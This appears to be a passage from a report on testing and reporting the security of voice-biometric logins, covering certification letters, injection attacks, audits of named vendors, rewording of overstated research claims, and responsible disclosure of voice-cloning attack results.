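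Other vendors publish more ambitious figures. Biometric Update's *Third party test shows ID R&D leap forward in voice biometrics accuracy* reports a false acceptance rate of one in 50,000 for a system that checks both a wake word and a command, and that rejected 9.9% of genuine attempts on average. Confirming one in 50,000 with 95% confidence takes about 150,000 independent trials with no false acceptances. Neurotechnology publishes curves for its VeriSpeak software that show the false rejection rate across a range of false acceptance rates. A bank can use these curves, like Veridas's published table, to look up the setting it intends to use.

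Microsoft's transparency documentation for speaker recognition mainly explained how customers could measure accuracy themselves. It suggested starting with 1,000 trials. Even if all of them were impostor attempts and the service rejected every one, the customer could conclude only that the false acceptance rate was probably below 0.3%, which is 30 times NIST's limit. A pilot of that size is too small to establish that a login is secure, though it can reveal a badly chosen threshold.

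### What a spoofing certificate covers

Laboratories test spoofing countermeasures under a different standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). A "presentation attack" is made at the capture device, which for voice is the microphone. The standard requires separate results for each attack type and illustrates the reason with two systems. One detects every attack of nine types but none of a tenth, and the other detects 85% of each type. The first has the higher average, 90%, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type will get in every time.

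A letter from the US laboratory iBeta (2024) certifies a Veridas product called Voice Shield.

| Item | What the letter discloses |
|---|---|
| Version | Voice Shield v0.1.0, with das-Peak v2.24.0rc3 on the server |
| Device | iPhone 12, through the Telegram app |
| Dates | 25 November to 6 December 2024 |
| Attacks | 900, with a target of 150 per type |
| Attacks classified as genuine | 0% |
| Genuine speech classified as an attack | Left to the final report |
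| Names of the attack types | Not given |
| Number of speakers | Not given |
| Detection threshold | Not given |

If the testers completed all 150 attacks for each type, the 900 attacks covered six types. If none of 150 independent attacks of one type succeeded, the true success rate for that type could still be as high as 2%. At that rate, an attacker with six independent tries would have an 11% chance of getting through. The uncertainty is larger if the testers used only a few voices.

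The missing false-alarm rate is more serious, since a detector that flagged everybody would also have stopped all 900 attacks. The 2023 standard includes a measure that would expose such a detector, the sum of the attack acceptance rate and the false rejection rate, but it applies to a full verification system. Voice Shield only labels a voice as authentic or a spoof, so the letter contains no evidence about whether a Veridas verifier would accept the wrong person.

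This was a Level 1 test, the lowest of three levels. The attackers could use only simple, readily available methods and had eight hours per attack type, but volunteers gave them high-quality recordings. It is unclear from the letter whether the testers used voice cloning, which many people would now call readily available. Biometric Update's *Veridas voice biometrics confirmed compliant with ISO PAD standard in iBeta test* reports that an earlier Veridas product, ECHO, passed a Level 1 test in which testers played voices through a loudspeaker. The server software's version number includes "rc3", which usually means a third release candidate, so customers may be running a different version.

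In a second letter, iBeta (2025) reports that none of its 1,800 attacks on Youverse's voice software succeeded, 900 on an Android phone and 900 on an iPhone. This letter has the same gaps as the first.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, publishes more of its rules. According to the revision history in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), in 2021 the group cut the number of people enrolled for attack tests from 25 to 15 and raised the number of attack types at its Level B from six to eight. The 2021 rules limited attack acceptance to 15% at one certification level and 7% at another, so a product could pass even if some attacks succeeded. The voice part of the scheme covers logins on a personal device that stores the template itself, which is not how a bank's call centre works.

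### Audio that never reaches a microphone

An attacker can also replace the microphone's recording with another before the service extracts any features. A draft standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), calls this an injection attack and confirms that the presentation-attack standards do not cover it. A certificate like Veridas's therefore does not cover audio that a manipulated app sends in place of live speech. The same should apply to synthetic speech that a computer feeds straight into a phone call, since no handset microphone captures it.

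The difference between injecting audio and playing it aloud matters when comparing these tests with the outside ones. Chen and colleagues uploaded files to Azure, which is closer to injection. A product could accept 0% of attacks played through a loudspeaker and still accept most uploaded files.

Europe already has a specification for injection tests, CEN/TS 18099. The scope given in SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026) includes systems with one or several kinds of biometric, and Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* names voice among them. In practice, the work centres on faces. When iBeta began offering these tests in 2026, its staff described fake webcams and altered camera software in a sponsored article, Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). According to the article, the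 international version is expected in 2027. A separate proposal, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection* (2026), would standardise tests of deepfake detectors, but in March it was only at the start of voting.

### What happened after audits of face analysis

Outside audits that named the companies had measurable results in face analysis. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ guessed the sex of 1,270 members of parliament from photographs. The test needed only ordinary customer access. The products made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men but many on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the test on the same photographs and added two companies.

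| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the original audit released new versions within seven months. The audit probably contributed, but the study cannot prove it because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first audit. The companies could also have tuned their products to a public set of photographs. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own similar dataset, roughly a fifth of the rate outsiders later measured.

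No comparable pair of audits appears to exist for speaker verification. The best-known audit of named voice services tested speech-to-text. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

The nearest equivalent for speaker recognition is *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics* (2022), in which Xingyu Chen and colleagues tested one commercial product and five research systems on 300 people. Accuracy was up to 12% lower for Latino speakers than for white speakers, and slightly higher for women than for men. However, the team tested identification rather than verification, and used non-speech vocal sounds. In *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), Wiebke Toussaint Hutiri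 and Aaron Ding studied open verification models and found that women had worse results than men, as did people from outside the US. Which group gets worse results evidently depends on the model, the task and the recordings, so a bank cannot assume that either study's results apply to its own service.

Wenger and colleagues found large differences by sex and accent on Azure in how often clones succeeded, not in how often real customers got through. Differences by age seem to have received even less attention. According to Biometric Update's *BixeLab addresses market confusion around biometrics testing with new resources*, part of the ISO/IEC 19795 series already covers tests for demographic differences, so the lack of a method is not what prevents this testing.

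### What the vendor controls

When a vendor commissions a test, it usually has a say in the protocol and decides whether to make the test public. Idiap, a Swiss research institute, is unusually open about this arrangement in *Swiss Biometrics Center (SBC)*. For a custom evaluation, Idiap agrees on the protocol with the client and usually signs a non-disclosure agreement. The client gets a confidential report and, if it wants one, a letter it can publish. Idiap lists 13 evaluations, all of face or finger products, and marks the letter as "Not requested" for three.

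A vendor that chooses when to test and what to publish can make its product look better even if the laboratory does everything properly. A countermeasure that misses one attack in 500 has a 16.5% chance of stopping 900 independent attacks in a row. If the vendor commissions three such tests and publishes only a clean result, the chance that at least one is clean rises to 42%. The vendor may have fixed a real weakness between tests, but readers cannot tell whether it did unless they know about the failures.

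A customer can commission the test instead. New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs did this for a face-verification product and published the report, BixeLab's *Identity Check Bias Evaluation* (2024), which names the exact version tested. A large bank has enough bargaining power to ask a voice vendor for the same, and could have the laboratory test the bank's own threshold and call flow. However, a customer also has reasons to avoid bad publicity, especially if it has already deployed the product.

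### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and see outputs. A system can pass every test an auditor thinks of and still fail on an input nobody tried. With "white-box" access to the model's internal calculations, an auditor can search for failures much more efficiently, examine components separately and find out why they fail. The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

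Experiments on open speaker models support the point about searching. A tester who had only Hwang and colleagues' finished clips would have badly underestimated their iterative attack, which used feedback from the scores. White-box access gives a tester even more guidance than scores.

Vendors can object that deeper access endangers trade secrets and could help attackers if the model leaked. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that runs white-box tests without releasing the model, under contracts like those financial auditors sign. Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur are more cautious in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They regard black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it balances the auditor's needs against trade secrets and privacy. They would decide on further access based on the claim being tested.

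That approach suits speaker verification. A fraudster on the phone cannot see inside the model, so a white-box success rate would overstate the risk from an ordinary call. To estimate that risk, the auditor needs the bank's threshold, countermeasure settings and limit on attempts far more than the model's weights. But when a vendor claims to stop every expected kind of attack, as Veridas does, the claim covers attacks nobody has tried yet. White-box access is the better way to look for a counterexample, and the auditor can then play any counterexample over a real phone line to see if it still works.

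## How to word and document a result

Most people who hear about a security study hear only one sentence about it, usually containing one percentage. Researchers therefore have to choose a claim that their evidence supports and state the most important conditions in the same sentence as the number. They also need to publish enough detail for others to check the claim after the service has changed or closed.

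### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Evidence it adds | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| An open model accepted the clips | A named model, a stated threshold and baselines | Hong and colleagues, ECAPA-TDNN |
| A named service accepted them at a threshold the researchers chose | Responses from the vendor's own system | Chen and colleagues, Azure, 61.86% |
| The service accepted them at the vendor's or a customer's setting | The decision a real customer would have received | Chen and colleagues, Jingdong, 66% |
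| A complete login let the caller in | Every check passed in one session, within the limit on attempts | Journalists' calls to their own accounts |
| Customers in general are exposed | Success rates for many kinds of customer at several institutions | None |

A successful test on an open model shows that the attack works on at least one system of the same general type as the commercial service. Testing a named service includes the effects of the vendor's training data, architecture and audio processing, which researchers would otherwise have to guess. But if the researchers chose the threshold, the attack's success rate partly reflects that choice. A result at the vendor's default threshold applies to any customer who kept it, while one measured at a particular bank's setting applies to that bank.

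Researchers can claim that an attack gets through a complete login only if they have tested its parts together. *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021) describes a verifier whose equal error rate rose from 2.5% with ordinary impostors to over 50% with the most effective synthetic and converted speech. But a good countermeasure could have stopped many of those clips before they reached the verifier, so the paper recommends assessing the countermeasure and verifier together.

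A calculated rate does not meet this standard, however many components it includes. Kassis and Hengartner calculated a combined rate for Amazon's verifier and countermeasures that Amazon is not known to have used. Their results support separate claims about the verifier and the countermeasures, and an estimate for a hypothetical login that combines them.

A claim about customers in general, such as "voice authentication is broken" or "voice authentication is safe", would need tests of complete logins at several banks, with customers of both sexes and different accents, and attackers who had only the information a criminal could realistically get. No published study comes close to testing all of this.

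Researchers also have to distinguish whether an attack can succeed from how often it does. A reporter who gets into her own account has stronger evidence that an attack can succeed than the Azure studies do, but she can't say how often attacks succeed.

### A minimum record

The table lists what a tester should publish with any result on a closed voice service. The right-hand column gives these details for Kamel, Sood and colleagues' test on Azure, where their paper reports them.

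| Entry | What to record | The Azure test |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Exact name, region and interface version | Azure speaker verification, no region or version |
| Test dates | First and last query, and the date of each run | Missing |
| Task | Verification or identification, and what the speaker has to say | Verification, speech requirement unclear |
| Threshold | Its value, who set it and how | Missing, probably Microsoft's default |
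| Enrolment data | Source and length, and whether the attacker had the same recordings | Five LibriSpeech recordings per speaker in the general design |
| Speakers and clips | Number of each, with sex, language and accent | No count for Azure |
| Baselines | Genuine speech, strangers and unaltered clones | Genuine speech only |
| Attempts | Number allowed, and number used for each success | Up to 300 allowed, number used missing |
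| Unit of success | Clip, speaker or session | Clip |
| Interval | 95% interval that allows for several clips per speaker | Missing |
| Failures and refusals | Rejected clips, error codes and recordings the service would not process | No separate count of errors |
| Type of figure | Measured or calculated, with the formula if calculated | Success rate measured, equal error rate probably calculated |
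| Reference set | Results before, during and after the study | Missing |
| Vendor's reply | Date of the report, the reply and any fix | No report to Microsoft mentioned |
| Current status | On sale, changed or closed, and the date of the last check | Retired on 30 September 2025 |

Most of these entries take a few words, and the whole record would fit on one page of an appendix. The authors could have filled nearly all the gaps from their own notes, but outsiders cannot fill them now because the service has closed. Even the general design is uncertain, since one version of the paper describes 80 LibriSpeech speakers and another describes 40.

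The interval can change how a result reads more than any other entry. Chen and colleagues' 61.86% on Azure comes from five target speakers. No interval accompanies it in their main results, but a rough one is possible if clips of the same speaker are correlated at 0.25, the value that Wenger and colleagues' results imply for LibriSpeech clones on Azure. The effective sample then cannot exceed 5 / 0.25, or 20, however many clips the team made. With 2.78 as the factor for five speakers, the margin is at least:

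2.78 × √(0.6186 × 0.3814 / 20) ≈ 30 percentage points

A result of 61.86% from five speakers is better reported as "about 60% of clips, from five speakers." The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 92%, so the two decimal places are accurate for the clips tested but almost useless for predicting the result with another five speakers.

### What existing reporting rules cover

ISO/IEC 19795-1, the standard for biometric performance tests, is partly suited to outside testers because it works from a system's scores and decisions and does not require knowledge of the algorithm. It also sets requirements for recording test data and reporting results. The contents list from DIN, the German standards body, includes sections on the uncertainty of estimates, record keeping, test details, summary statistics, and plots of error rates against the threshold.

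A tester can use the standard for the study's genuine speakers and strangers, but has to take the reporting rules for attack clips from the separate standard on presentation attacks.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Machine-readable test data for biometric testing and reporting* defines a file format for test reports. Each file records the date, laboratory, accreditation body, manner of testing, test size and accuracy, and the format includes a way to detect tampering. A university team has no accreditation body to list, but it could publish the rest in this format, which would make studies much easier to compare.

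*REFORMS* (2023) is a 32-item checklist for research that uses machine learning to answer scientific questions. Its items include defining the population a claim covers, describing the data, reporting uncertainty and explaining where the findings may not hold. These apply to an attack study. Other items fit less well because the checklist is for researchers who use a model as a tool. In an attack study, researchers are testing the model itself, and they cannot publish its code or recreate the computer system it ran on.

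Neither document was written for a system that may change during the test without the tester's knowledge. A laboratory normally knows which version of a product it received, but an outsider has to record the region, interface version and reference-set results instead. The vendor's reply and the current status of the service also belong in the record, since they may be the only evidence of a later change. The enrolment data, required phrase and threshold matter in any voice test. With a closed service, unlike an open one, the tester probably cannot find out which threshold real customers use.

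### Hong and colleagues' abstract

The first sentence of the abstract by Hong and colleagues is about the general threat from audio deepfakes and can stay as it is. The other sentences contain five statements about the study.

| Published wording | Wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The study evaluates "state-of-the-art speaker authentication systems" | We tested one speaker verifier, an ECAPA-TDNN model that we trained ourselves. |
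| Cloning models "trained on very small samples" | We trained three open cloning tools on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. |
| They "can easily bypass commercial speaker verification systems" | At a threshold meant to accept one stranger in 10,000, the verifier accepted 43% to 83% of the clones, depending on the tool. We did not test a commercial service. |
| Spoofing detectors "struggle to generalize across different methods of audio synthesis" | Our best detector's equal error rate rose from 0.83% on speech from these tools to 24.84% on a small set that included eight other systems. On two public English datasets it was 3.48% and 4.59%. |
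| The findings "call for a reconsideration of security measures" | Banks that accept a voice match alone should test their systems with current cloning tools and consider adding a second check. |

The new version drops "commercial" and "easily" but adds that even a very strict threshold accepted a large share of clones. This is the study's most worrying result, and the abstract omits it. A bank's security team would learn more from it than from the original sentence.

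The statement about detectors was also too broad. The team compared five detectors on speech from the three cloning tools but reported results on other synthesis systems for only one. That detector's error rate rose far less on the English datasets than on the small set, so the size of the increase depends heavily on the test data.

### The Waterloo press release

The University of Waterloo had a harder task because it wrote its release for people who would not read the paper. The table covers the release's claims about results and omits its background on how voice authentication works.

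| Published wording | Wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "up to a 99% success rate after only six tries" | From separate tests, the researchers calculated a 99% chance of success within six independent tries against the two weakest combinations of verifier and spoofing detector. Both combinations used research software. |
| The method "can fool most voice authentication systems within six attempts" | The calculated chance was above 50% for 47 of 70 combinations. Only one of the five verifiers was a commercial product. |
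| Altered speech is "indistinguishable from authentic audio" | Before the changes, the detectors accepted 2% to 4% of the synthetic clips. Afterwards they accepted 12% to 66%. |
| Against Amazon, "a 10 per cent success rate in one four-second attack", later over 40% | Amazon's verifier accepted 65% of the altered clips at a threshold the researchers chose. It had no spoofing detector then. Amazon has since added one, which the researchers have not tested. |
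| Existing countermeasures are "critically flawed" | All 14 detectors in the study accepted more synthetic speech after the changes. |

The correction makes the Amazon figure larger, because a direct measurement replaces a rate that was probably calculated. A reader should also know that the verifier accepted slightly more of the clips before any changes than after, so Amazon's result is evidence about synthetic speech in general, not about the new method.

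The word "indistinguishable" was wrong for human listeners as well as for detectors. Kassis and Hengartner ran a listening test with 20 valid responses. When participants compared an altered clip with a genuine recording of the same person, half judged the speakers to be different, compared with 18% for two genuine recordings of one person.

Some of the overstatement began in the paper, which describes the five verifiers as "renowned" although three were models that the researchers had built with an open toolkit. IT Brew repeated the word, and its headline reduced the study to a team that "breaks voice-authentication systems". Researchers cannot control headlines, but they can put the number, the product and the main condition in one sentence, so that a reporter can copy an accurate version without having to look for the condition elsewhere.

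### The 98% on Azure

Kamel, Sood and colleagues draw several conclusions from their results on verifiers. Only one of those results, the 98% on Azure, is for a commercial service.

| Published wording | Wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "The key finding is the attack's universal effectiveness" | The attack succeeded at least 87% of the time against two open verifiers and one commercial service. |
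| Success was "at least 87% across all tested systems", including Azure | Azure accepted 98% of our attack clips when we allowed up to 300 submissions per clip. It also rejected about 24% of genuine recordings. We tested verification on Azure, not identification. |
| The result applies to "systems deployed in real-world applications" | We tested Microsoft's verifier alone. We did not test a customer's login, with its own threshold, spoofing detector and limit on attempts. |
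| Simulated phone and loudspeaker tests confirm "practical applicability in real-world environments" | The attack still succeeded at least 99.5% of the time against the two open verifiers in these simulations. We report no such test on Azure. |

The 98% figure remains in the new version because nothing in the paper contradicts it. A commercial verifier accepted nearly all the attack clips at some point, and that deserved Microsoft's attention. The result does not show what the new method contributed, because the paper has no Azure result for unaltered clones.

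If the team logged every submission, it may still be able to strengthen its claim by reporting how many clips passed within three or five attempts, which would be far more relevant to a bank than the rate within 300. The log probably would not supply the missing baseline, because the published algorithm alters each clip before first submitting it.

The best version of the sentence has blanks that only the authors can fill in: "Between [dates], Azure speaker verification accepted [number] of [number] attack clips, imitating [number] speakers, at a threshold of [value], with up to 300 submissions per clip."

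### Telling the vendor

Chen and colleagues give the fullest account of disclosure. They wrote to TalentedSoft by email and used the official vulnerability-report sites of Microsoft, iFlytek, Jingdong, Apple, Google and Alibaba. Each report included details of the attack, code to reproduce it, demonstration audio and video, the likely causes and suggested defences.

All seven vendors thanked the researchers, but the paper gives a more specific reply for only two of them, a bounty from iFlytek and a promised plan from TalentedSoft. Because a vendor can send thanks without confirming a weakness, or promise a plan without fixing anything, a published record should say whether the vendor acknowledged the report, reproduced the attack, disputed it or shipped a change, with a date for each. It should also say if the vendor never answered.

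Researchers usually agree on a publication date with the vendor to give it time to respond. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally allows 90 days. A voice vendor might reasonably ask for longer if it has to retrain a model and rebuild its customers' templates, but an open-ended delay would leave those customers uninformed.

Disclosure is still worthwhile after a service closes, because the vendor may have a related product. Microsoft retired its Azure service and then announced voice verification for its call-centre software. Outsiders don't know how much the two products share, but Microsoft does, so it can judge whether a finding about the first applies to the second.

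### Accounts, voices and details to withhold

Chen and colleagues enrolled the target speakers on the commercial interfaces, so no voice in those tests was linked to a real financial or social account. For the voice assistants, which did have accounts attached, the team used its own devices and stopped as soon as an attack got past authentication, without opening anything private. Stopping at that point is a good rule for any live test, because reading a balance or a message adds risk without improving the measurement. Testers still need the bank's permission to test a live account, even one they own.

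Volunteers should agree separately to the recording, the cloning, the upload to a vendor and any publication of the clips. A volunteer may be willing to help test a verifier but not want an imitation of their voice online. Hwang and colleagues used only public datasets and concluded that they did not need ethics board approval. That may be right under their institutions' rules, but the people in a public dataset have not necessarily agreed to be imitated. A team should ask identifiable people before publishing synthetic clips of them.

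Researchers disagree about how much code to release. Kassis and Hengartner published their source code to help others build defences. Hwang and colleagues released a minimal version and withheld their trained attack models, but they promise the full source code once a conference accepts the paper. A full release lets other researchers check the result and smaller vendors test their own products. It also saves attackers work, especially if the target is still on sale and unfixed.

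For a live service, the safer course is to publish the complete test record but withhold ready-to-run attack software, trained attack models, settings tuned to that service and clips that the service still accepts. Researchers should give these to the vendor privately, and an independent laboratory could hold a copy. They can also publish a checksum of the withheld files to prove later that nobody has changed them. Success rates, baselines and the number of attempts should stay public because they help a bank judge its risk and give an attacker little practical help.

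### Whether careful wording lets vendors off

Some researchers will object that each of the 15 entries in the record gives a vendor another way to dismiss the result. Its press office can reply that the threshold was unrealistic, the clips were old or the product has changed since. Customers may then assume that a real weakness doesn't matter outside the lab. A blunt claim at least gets attention, which may be an outsider's only way to put pressure on the vendor.

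The risk is real, and leaving out the conditions does not remove it. When reporters got past the voice checks at Lloyds and Santander, both banks still answered that they knew of no such fraud. Vague figures are also easy to dismiss. Kamel, Sood and colleagues set aside the Waterloo team's combined results partly because those results rely on a cumulative metric, which the researchers call "not descriptive enough". That objection does not apply to the direct measurement on Amazon's verifier.

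A dated claim with a limited scope is harder for a vendor to dismiss. If a paper reports that a named service accepted 66% of certain clips in a certain month at the default threshold, the vendor needs evidence to dispute the measurement or show that it has changed the product. The vendor can answer a broad claim such as "voice authentication is broken" just by pointing to one attack that failed.

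The audits of face-analysis products described earlier are encouraging because precise wording evidently did not stop the companies from responding. *Gender Shades* gave precise error rates for named products, and all three companies soon released new versions. The wording may not have been the reason, since the findings also attracted a lot of publicity.

As the objection says, a long list of limitations hides the finding in an abstract or press release. Only conditions that could change a reader's decision belong there, and the rest can go in the record. Words such as "may" and "potentially" are a poor substitute for stating the conditions in either place, because they weaken a claim without specifying when it applies. For Amazon's verifier, one sentence is enough: "Before Amazon added a spoofing detector, Voice ID accepted 65% of our synthetic clips at a threshold that also let in 6% of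 strangers."

Amazon could truthfully have answered that the product had changed. A customer could then have asked what share of the same clips the new version accepted, with the detector on and the threshold at the customer's setting.
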